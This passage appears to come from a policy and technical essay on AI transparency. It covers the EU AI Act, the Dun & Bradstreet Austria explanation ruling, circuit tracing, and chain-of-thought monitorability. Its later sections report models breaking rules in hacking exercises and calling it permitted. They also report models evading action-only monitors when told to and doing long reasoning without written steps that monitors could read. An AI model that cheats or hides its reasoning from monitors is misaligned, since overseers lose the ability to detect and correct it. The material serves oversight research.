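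Many existing systems will also stay outside the rules for longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The bank's network could therefore remain exempt from Article 13 for years if the software firm makes no significant design changes.

### A refused phone contract

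Article 13 gives no rights directly to people whom a system refuses. Their rights come mainly from the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court gave its fullest account of what that phrase requires.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data-protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. The information it sent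 her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which didn't fit with the refusal.

In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had not told her enough to understand how it reached the score. The ruling became final, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so. In its view, the agency had already met its duty, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged the council before a Viennese court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list had four items:

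- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to give the customer a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check all this. In 2022 the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires the agency to disclose this much.

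The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words closer to "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish stress importance. The English and German words suggest that the information is both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the right's main purpose, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. People can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

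The Court concluded that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in getting from her data to the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and must let her understand which of her personal data the system used. The word "actually" means that the explanation has to be faithful. The Court added that if the agency's real profiling of CK differed from the result it gave her, the agency had to explain the difference.

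Disclosing an algorithm or other complex formula is not enough, and neither is describing every step in detail, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. A company therefore can't comply by sending the customer a file she can't use. The GDPR also doesn't necessarily require the company to disclose the full algorithm. The expert had treated the formula as part of the minimum, but the Court asked what the customer could understand and do.

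The Court also held that a complicated system does not relieve a company of the duty to explain. Taken literally, this means that a company that cannot explain a model's decisions should not let the model make them by itself. But the GDPR right to an explanation covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a loan officer really weighs the score and makes the decision herself, it may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act could help in such cases, because it entitles people to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision about them.

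### An explanation by changed data

The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient, for example, to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

Suppose a credit agency starts everyone at 420 points and adds 10 for each €100 of monthly income. It subtracts 30 points for each late payment and another 30 for living in a district where many people default. A phone company accepts only customers with at least 500 points. One applicant earns €1,400 a month, has two late payments on file and lives in one of those districts. Her score is 420 + 140 − 60 − 30 = 470, so the phone company refuses her.

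| What changes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 470 | Refused |
| Income of €1,600 | 490 | Refused |
| Income of €1,700 | 500 | Accepted |
| One late payment instead of two | 500 | Accepted |
| A different district | 500 | Accepted |

The agency could write to her that she scored 470 and needed 500, and that the phone company would have accepted her with an income of €1,700 or with one late payment instead of two. If she has paid late only once, she now knows that her file contains a mistake and that correcting it would change the outcome, so she can contest the decision without seeing the formula.

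The method also works for a neural network that nobody understands, because the agency only has to change an entry and rerun the network. A bank could do the same with a network it bought from someone else. An outsider with the same version of the network can check the explanation by repeating the run, provided the company has kept that version and the applicant's inputs, so good logs also help customers who never see them.

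Ostmann and Dorobantu regard this kind of explanation as one of the more reliable, but it leaves a lot out. The letter above omits the district, although living elsewhere would also have changed the result. A customer who wants to know whether the agency penalises her neighbourhood couldn't tell from this letter, even though every sentence in it is true. The letter would probably fail the Court's test, because she must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The counterfactuals would have to be accompanied by a list of all that data.

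With more inputs, someone has to choose which changes to report. A fraud screen with 87 inputs has 3,741 possible pairs of inputs to change, and each input could be changed by different amounts. A company may prefer to mention income, which sounds reasonable, over an input that would embarrass it. It may also mention changes the customer cannot make.

Each line of the table also holds only if everything else stays the same. If the applicant changes jobs to earn €1,700, a network that also counts time in the current job could give her a lower score. A counterfactual is good evidence about the decision the system made, but much weaker evidence about the next one, especially if the provider has updated the model in the meantime.

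### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would endanger a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a general exclusion like this is incompatible with the GDPR, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the customer gets.

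The Viennese court had worried that a company could give a customer false information if she could not check it, which would make the right worthless. The ruling partly solves this problem, because a judge or an official can compare the formula with the letter the customer received. The official is bound by professional secrecy, so the formula need not become public.

However, the customer still can't make that comparison herself. She is entitled to a copy of her data and the credit profile the agency produced, so she can spot a wrong entry. But to find out whether the explanation is faithful, she has to persuade an authority or a court to check it, and most people who are refused a €10 phone contract presumably won't try. How often companies give customers false explanations will probably depend more on how often authorities check than on the wording of the right to an explanation.

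### Who decides what is sufficient

Critics object that wording like this leaves others to decide later how much transparency is sufficient. Under Article 13, the first to decide is usually the provider, which wants to sell the system, and under the GDPR it is the company that refused the customer. Courts may eventually correct these decisions, but in CK's case more than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the Court's judgment, which left the Viennese court to apply the test. Meanwhile, the Federal Administrative Court had found the agency's information insufficient, and Vienna's city council had found the same information sufficient.

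Harmonised standards could make such disagreements rarer, but they also raise a problem about who decides. ETUC notes that all ongoing standards projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. DIN's English edition of the draft on human oversight costs at least €105.20. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, argues that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission should meet the usual legal requirements for openness when it has them developed. Openness matters especially for Article 13, because the standard may be the only text that defines "sufficiently".

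The case for the functional wording is that a fixed technical threshold would fit few systems. The expert's list for CK, for example, suits an agency that adds up points for age, address and so on, because its formula fits on a page and gives the same points to all values within a range. A neural network's formula has millions of numbers and usually no such ranges. A law that copied the list would have required some companies to disclose useless information and not what their customers needed. The AI Act's list for biometric logs would likewise not suit a loan-screening network, which has no reference database and produces no matches.

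Functional wording also stays applicable longer as technology changes. "Enable deployers to interpret" can apply to a points table or a chatbot, and the requirement becomes more demanding as explanation methods improve. IEEE 7001, by contrast, ranked "why" functions partly by how hard they were to build in 2021.

This is a good argument against writing a fixed list of contents into law, but it doesn't justify having no fixed test. If the threshold is what people can do with the information, somebody can test whether they can do it. The software firm could give 20 loan officers its instructions and 50 past applications, 10 of which the network had scored badly wrong. If the officers caught an average of eight of the ten errors, compared with three without the instructions, that would be evidence that the instructions enable them to use the output appropriately. An agency could send volunteers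 refusal letters based on files with a planted mistake and count how many found it.

A standard could specify how to run such a trial and set a higher pass mark when the stakes are higher. Neither Article 13 nor the Court's judgment requires a trial. Trials would be expensive for a small provider, and the results would depend on who took part. But an authority could repeat a trial and compare the figures, which it cannot do with a provider's opinion that its instructions are clear.

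## Tracing a single answer through a language model

A counterfactual letter doesn't show how the system turned a customer's data into her score. To learn that, someone has to follow the computation, which is hardest in large neural networks. Two theoretical results limit any explanation of this kind, and both affect how a threshold should be worded. Even so, Anthropic's researchers have traced step by step how a language model produced some of its answers, and have published figures on how often this works.

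### Short explanations of whole models

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model. He measures a function's complexity by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. His Complexity Gap Theorem states that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output on at least one input. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its shortest program would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

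Even for a simple form, most possible rules for accepting or refusing it have no short, exact explanation. A form with ten yes-or-no questions can be filled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for which versions to accept. A rule picked at random generally can't be written down more briefly than by listing its 1,024 answers, at one bit each. There are fewer than 2²⁰¹ possible explanations of up to 200 bits, or about 25 characters of text, so fewer than one rule in 10²⁴⁷ has an exact explanation that short.

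Allowing some errors hardly helps with a random rule. If an explanation may be wrong on 102 of the 1,024 forms, about a tenth, it can fit at most 2⁴⁷⁹ rules, so all the 200-bit explanations together still cover fewer than one rule in 10¹⁰⁰.

But real models are not random functions. They work on new cases only because they have learned regularities, and those regularities make a short description possible. "Accept anyone with at least six yes answers" covers all 1,024 forms in one line. If a model follows that rule on all but three forms, the rule matches the model's answers on 99.7% of forms, and listing the three exceptions takes about 30 more bits.

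Whether anyone needs to know the exceptions depends on who fills in those forms. If one of the exceptions is the usual form for people who have just moved to the country, 99.7% of forms could cover a much smaller share of applicants. Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to specify how much error is acceptable, and on which inputs. Rao's definitions separate the average error from the worst error on any input, and a regulator would have to choose between them. He also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold for a limited range of inputs.

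Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. This trilemma applies to a law that demands a simple and exact account of an entire complex model. The letter that the Court of Justice thought might suffice for a refused customer can be short and still be true, because it doesn't stand in for the whole scoring system. A legal limit based on the trilemma would also be hard to enforce, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a model. Program length is also an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to understand, since a few lines of code can produce output that looks random to anyone who reads it.

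### Two inputs that carry the same information

The other result concerns a more modest kind of explanation, a ranking of which inputs mattered most. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, placing one input above another whenever the model relies on it more.
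- It is stable, staying the same when the developer retrains the model.
- It is complete, deciding the order of every pair of inputs.

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, from a tax return and from bank statements, and the two figures always agree. One training run produces a model that gives 10 points per €100 of income on the tax return and ignores the bank statements. A second run, with a different random start, produces a model that does the reverse. Both models give every applicant the same score. A faithful ranking of the inputs by importance puts the tax return first for one model and the bank statements first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that puts the same input first for both models is wrong about one of them, and a ranking that ties the two inputs is incomplete.

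The theorem applies to correlated inputs, even if they aren't identical, when different training runs can favour them in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues give the example of annual income and debt-to-income ratio. SHAP is a widely used method that divides a model's score among its inputs. Over 20 training runs on the same data, it can rank income as the main factor about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

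The size of the problem varies. For models that add up many decision trees, their simplest formula predicts that when two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the model uses the favoured input 5.3 times as much as the other. In their experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on that formula.

They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the importance of each input across them and reporting a tie where the remaining difference could be noise. The average describes what models trained in this way tend to rely on, which helps an auditor check whether a lender's method relies on a proxy for ethnicity. It is the wrong explanation for a refused applicant, because European law entitles her to the procedure "actually applied", and only one of those models refused her. The lender should explain that model's decision to her,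 even if the explanation is less stable than the average.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers can still follow one answer closely despite both results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from 2024, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by having memorised a similar sentence.

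To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a map of the steps between a text and the next piece of output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a substitute for part of the model. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the neuron blocks' output using far more units, called features, while penalising it for using many at once. Their largest substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

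Because few features are active at a time, many of them stand for something a person can name. Researchers look at the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly, and if the passages are all about Texas, they label it "Texas". These labels are human judgments and can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked their addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that they had mislabelled several from text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum that ends in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

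The researchers then link the features. For a single prompt, they hold the attention heads at the settings they had in the real model, so that the effects of features on one another can be summed. The strength of a link is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, a "say Austin" feature might receive 4 units from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital" and 1 directly from "Dallas" (these numbers are invented).

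"Say Austin" might also receive 2 of its 10 units from an error term. The substitute doesn't reproduce the neuron blocks perfectly, so the researchers add a term at each layer and token for the difference. Nobody can interpret these terms, and nothing in the graph leads into them, so in this example the graph accounts for 80% of what activated "say Austin".

With the error terms included, the graph reproduces the real model's output on that prompt exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this must happen, because the error terms absorb whatever the features miss. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is good. The size of the error terms is more informative.

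A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links, so a program removes the features and links that contribute least to the output. Ameisen and colleagues report figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important features the graph explains.

| Features and other points kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
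| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to understand therefore leaves out part of the explanation, much as one would expect from Rao's theorem. The researchers then group related features by hand, so that several features about Texas become one box. The resulting Dallas diagram has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin", and direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin". Haiku appears to have used the two-step route and a memorised shortcut at the same time.

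These findings describe the substitute, so the last step is to test them on the real model. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features inside Haiku. The "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model gave words that were not capitals. Then they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

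The Sacramento result is strong evidence that the answer depended on an internal representation of the state. If the model had only memorised "Dallas, Austin", we would not expect the intervention to make it name California's capital. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the output their most important check, because their method of intervening guarantees some of the effects on other features.

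### What the graphs capture and what they miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave insight they judged satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to quantify precisely. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the substitute without error terms, using prompts on which an 18-layer research model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The substitute's top choice matched the model's in about half of the cases.

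Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error terms. The completeness score looks at each step separately and gives partial credit. The replacement score counts only the influence on the output that starts in the prompt rather than in an error term. If features and prompt words supply 80% of the input at every step, and an answer is three steps from the prompt, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Someone tracing an answer needs the whole path, and small gaps at each step compound along it.

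For a representative graph on the research model, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. So features accounted for most of the input to each important step, but nearly two-fifths of the influence on the output came from error terms.

In some cases, so much of the graph consists of error terms that the answer can't be traced. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled capital letters and spelling, the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace what had set off the refusal. The substitute model was trained on ordinary text and worked badly on text like this. Unusual inputs are often the ones an investigator cares about.

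The first graphs also failed to explain why attention heads attended to particular tokens. Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it answered "B", the option for 1945. The graph showed only that the "B" in the answer came from the "B" in the question, not how the model identified B as the right option.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap four months later. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and draws most on the tokens with the highest scores. Kamath and colleagues broke these scores down into pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the token being scored. In the history question, they found heads that gave higher scores to tokens carrying a "correct answer" feature. In another prompt, Haiku had to recall the name of an aunt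 mentioned earlier, Sally. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the current token's side of the scoring in certain heads, the model suggested generic names for aunts instead.

The extension has drawbacks. It uses a different kind of feature, and the effects that pass through the neuron blocks no longer simply add up, so a graph may hold only for one very specific prompt. It also provides no automatic way to find out why a head ignored the other tokens.

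### How far the figures have moved

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. The 2025 recipe lets the number of active features vary. Zhuo and colleagues fixed the total at 360 per token and let the substitute divide them among the layers, so that it could use more of them in the middle layers, which are hardest to reproduce.

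| Model and substitute | Replacement | Completeness | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model, separate substitute for each layer (2025) | 0.37 | 0.78 | One representative graph |
| 18-layer research model, features that act across layers (2025) | 0.61 | 0.80 | One representative graph |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, version of the 2025 recipe (2026) | 0.589 | 0.897 | Average of 100 prompts |
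| Qwen3-8B-Base, fixed total of active features (2026) | 0.617 | 0.902 | Average of 100 prompts |

The 2025 and 2026 rows are not directly comparable because the models and prompts differ. The last two rows can be compared fairly, and between them the new recipe raised the replacement score by 0.028, a real but small gain. Error terms still account for about 38% of the influence on the output. The prompts were also favourable, since Zhuo and colleagues kept only those that the model completed correctly.

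Adding features to the substitutes improves them slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cuts the unexplained share of the neuron blocks' behaviour by about 11%. That share is now 27%. If the trend held, reducing it to 10% would take about 500 times as many features, and training is already expensive.

Replacement scores can be higher on small models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports scores above 0.80 for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The paper also reports that after GPT-2 was retrained to use fewer attention connections, its graphs needed on average 3.4 times fewer attention heads to account for 90% of the effect. Changing a model to make it easier to trace may be more promising than trying to explain whatever ordinary training produces.

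Another way to reduce the error terms is to trace the model's own neurons instead of a substitute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that on Google's Gemma-2 models, neurons gave explanations about as compact as learned features did. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many learned features are "neurons in disguise". Using every neuron gives a perfect replacement score but leaves far too many to read. With only 10 to 100 units active, one published family of substitutes still scored higher than neurons, and another did not. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that traces attention from a single run of the model without a substitute.

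Some of the manual work is also becoming automatic. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studied a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, still relied on human experts to derive the final explanation from each graph. *ADAG* (2026) groups related features and describes them in words without human help. This could save a lot of time. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and each graph explains a single token. At that rate, explaining every token of a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours.

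These scores don't change the estimate of a quarter, because a high replacement score doesn't guarantee that a person learns anything from the graph. The models are also small by current standards. Kimi K2 has about 125 times as many parameters as the Qwen model.

### When several explanations fit

An internal explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out the others that would fit. The output alone is rarely enough. For example, "Austin" fits both the two-step explanation and the memorised one, and an intervention on "Texas" was needed to show that the model used the two-step path.

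The choice of substitute creates a harder version of this problem. Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two substitutes. One replaced each layer separately, and its graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The other let features act across layers, and the whole chain collapsed into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If that happens in the real model, the shorter graph omits it.

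The Qwen results raise a similar doubt. In the substitute by Zhuo and colleagues, the last layer has fewer than one active feature per token, because features from earlier layers produce part of its output. A step's position in the graph may therefore differ from its position in the model.

Interventions can narrow down the possible explanations of an answer, but the checks so far are coarse. Researchers usually suppress a whole group of features at the layer where this has the largest effect. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

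Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes inside the research model and the graph's version of it, then compared the effects. One layer later the effects were similar, with a score of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Over more layers the differences grew considerably. Larger substitutes also seemed slightly less faithful in this respect, even though they reproduce the model's activity better. A threshold based only on the replacement or completeness score could therefore favor a substitute that reproduces the model's activity through a different mechanism from the model's. Zhuo and colleagues didn't report an intervention test.

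### What a traced answer can support

Today, only researchers with white-box access can use attribution graphs. For many open models that could be anyone, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for generating the graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications by several organisations. For a closed model, only the developer and people it grants access can use them. A refused loan applicant would get nothing from a graph itself, but a short explanation based on it could help her if someone independent had checked it.

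A graph and a successful intervention can show that a particular mechanism contributed to a particular answer. They can't rule out other mechanisms, which could be in the error terms or in the three-quarters of prompts where the method gives little insight. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that tracing would find it a quarter of the time if it were there. If tracing finds nothing, the auditor's estimate should fall only to about 7.7%. Blind audits of models with planted goals can directly measure how much internal tools help. Correcting a faulty step is a separate problem from finding it, which matters especially for clinical models.

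A workable threshold would therefore apply to a specific positive claim, such as "this model works out the state before it names the capital". The test could follow the Dallas experiment, except that the auditor would choose the prompts. She might pick 50 American cities and, for each, have the developer replace the features for its state with those for another state. If the answer changed to the other state's capital in 41 cases, the success rate would be 82%. Cities for which the developer couldn't find the right features would have to count as failures, or the developer could improve its score by leaving out the hard ones. The auditor would also need to limit how strongly the developer may activate the new features, because Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer, notably when they swapped in places that were not US states.

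## Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is usually in ordinary language, so a person can read it in minutes, without the software, training, and hundreds of hours that attribution graphs require.

The written steps can also be part of the computation. A language model produces one token at a time, and each pass through its layers allows only a limited amount of work. When a problem needs more, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes. If asked how many minutes there are in three weeks, it might write "21 days", then "504 hours", then "30,240 minutes". If someone changed the second figure to 500 hours, the model would probably answer 30,000. A "why" function explains an answer only after the model has given it, so the explanation can't affect that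 answer.

Still, a model can write steps that had little to do with its answer, or leave out what decided it. Most people outside the developer also don't see the full text. *Beyond Training* (2026) checked companies' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models only summaries. Anthropic could return the reasoning in full or as a summary, but left it out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. So the main readers are the developer's own staff and the automated monitors they run.

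### Testing with a planted hint

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know what influenced its answer, so they plant an influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

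Models don't always give the same answer, so measuring this takes many runs. Suppose a model picks C in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and in 70 of 100 with it. The hint accounts for about 60 of those 70 answers, and the other 10 would probably have been C anyway. If the reasoning cites the hint as a reason for the answer in 15 runs, the rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Dividing by 70 would make the model look less faithful than it is.

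If the hint had raised the number only from 10 to 12, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Such questions add noise to the result. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a filtering method for this problem, along with most of the datasets from OpenAI's own tests.

The researchers must also decide what counts as an admission. The model might write that it is setting the professor's view aside and then reach C by a weak argument. A lenient scorer would count that mention of the professor as an admission, but a strict one would call the reasoning unfaithful, because the experiment showed that the professor's view did influence the answer.

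### What a rate of 25% is good for

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model's reasoning mentions the applicant's postcode in 25% of the decisions that the postcode influenced. Whether that is transparent enough depends on the purpose.

An auditor wants to know whether the model uses postcodes at all. If each decision that the postcode influenced has a 25% chance of mentioning it, reading ten of them gives her about a 94% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.75^10). If she wants at least two, in case the first is a fluke, her chance is about 76% with ten decisions and 98% with 20.

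A refused applicant can check the reasoning for only her own decision. If her postcode influenced that decision, there is a 75% chance that the reasoning doesn't mention the postcode. A monitor that has to stop a single harmful act, such as an AI agent deleting a company's records, would likewise have a 75% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of catching the act, the reasoning has to reveal such acts 95% of the time.

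The auditor's 94% also assumes that the ten decisions are independent, which they may not be. The model might mention the postcode in every application from a city and in no others. If a quarter of applications come from cities, the average is still 25%, but the auditor would find no mention of the postcode in ten rural applications. A threshold for this purpose should therefore specify how the auditor chooses her cases as well as the rate.

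### From faithful to monitorable

Faithful reasoning can still fail to reveal rule-breaking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave hacking exercises to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models broke the rules unprompted in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. Their reasoning didn't reliably flag this. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, and often as permitted. If a model's computation treated a forbidden shortcut as allowed, reasoning that called it allowed would be faithful, and a monitor looking for admissions of cheating would find none.

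For this reason, much of the recent work measures monitorability instead. OpenAI researchers defined it in December 2025 as "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the first model's actions, reasoning or both. Monitorability therefore depends partly on the monitor, so a better monitor can raise a model's score even when the model hasn't changed.

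OpenAI's December 2025 suite has three types of test, according to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which used six of its evaluations. In each, a monitor reads the model's reasoning but not its final answer.

- Intervention tests ask whether the monitor can spot an outside influence, such as an answer hint.
- Process tests ask whether the reasoning reveals the steps, such as which theorems the model used in a proof.
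- The remaining tests ask the monitor to predict a property of the answer, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task when it lacked the necessary information.

The suite's metric, g-mean², multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no innocent cases. Two monitors can get the same score even if one misses many more true cases and the other flags many more innocent ones.

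| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks caught | 80% | 73% |
| Innocent tasks cleared | 90% | 99% |
| g-mean² | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Harmful tasks flagged | 80 | 73 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |

A team that can review only 2,000 alerts has to use monitor B. A company that would rather delay thousands of harmless tasks than let through seven additional harmful ones might choose monitor A. A threshold should specify both rates, because the combined score doesn't show this tradeoff.

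Davies and Bearman (2026) argue in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that monitoring depends on five conditions, and they propose that developers report one indicator for each.

| Condition | What the developer would report | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex problems | Outside access to the raw text, and details of the model's architecture | The model reasons in its internal states instead |
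| People can read the text | A legibility score | The wording drifts away from ordinary language |
| The text matches the computation | Scores on a range of faithfulness tests | The model writes a justification after the fact |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour it misses | The monitor is too weak |
| Reasoning adds to what actions show | The gap between monitors with and without the reasoning | The gap shrinks |

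Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported all five indicators, though each indicator had been reported by at least one of them. The figures came mostly from the companies' own private tests, so outsiders could rarely reproduce them. Davies and Bearman deliberately leave the test methods unspecified, partly to make the indicators harder to game. They also set no pass marks, so a developer could report all five without establishing whether its model is monitorable enough.

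### Hard problems without written steps

The first condition used to hold almost automatically, because models could do little without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. For each model, it estimated how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model gets right half the time. This time horizon was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

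OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on the same tasks and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, at least five times that of GPT-5.5. On the old trend, a fivefold rise would have taken more than two years. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks.

AISI found a similar jump in mathematics. Without writing out its working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings. The best model AISI had tested before Astra managed problems that would take about six minutes. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening,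 some faster than they had expected.

If a model can't do a 30-minute calculation without writing, the absence of written reasoning is good evidence that it didn't do one. That inference fails for many problems with a model like Astra. Its written reasoning may be readable and accurate about the steps it includes but omit much of the work.

Researchers also track controllability, or how often a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. Low controllability is reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning when asked is less likely to shape it for reasons of its own. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI called models' poor performance on this test good news for monitoring. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes later tests on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed such instructions in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%,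 but Astra did so in 60.9%. AISI saw the same trend, although models still struggled to follow such instructions over tens of thousands of words.

Neither quantity measures monitorability directly. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with monitors' success across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the type of instruction and the evaluation. AISI's controllability tests also used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models control their written reasoning in ordinary use. But AISI also found that recent models, when told to get past monitors that saw only their actions, succeeded more often than earlier models did.

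A decline in monitorability makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, or the checks may catch less of its misbehaviour. If each model misbehaved 100 times, and the checks caught 80 cases in Sol and 40 in Astra, the number of warnings would halve. Independent evidence of what the checks miss could distinguish between the two explanations.

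AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies, AISI and elsewhere, warned that readable reasoning might be easily lost. It recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Researchers have since identified several decisions that do, and each involves a tradeoff.

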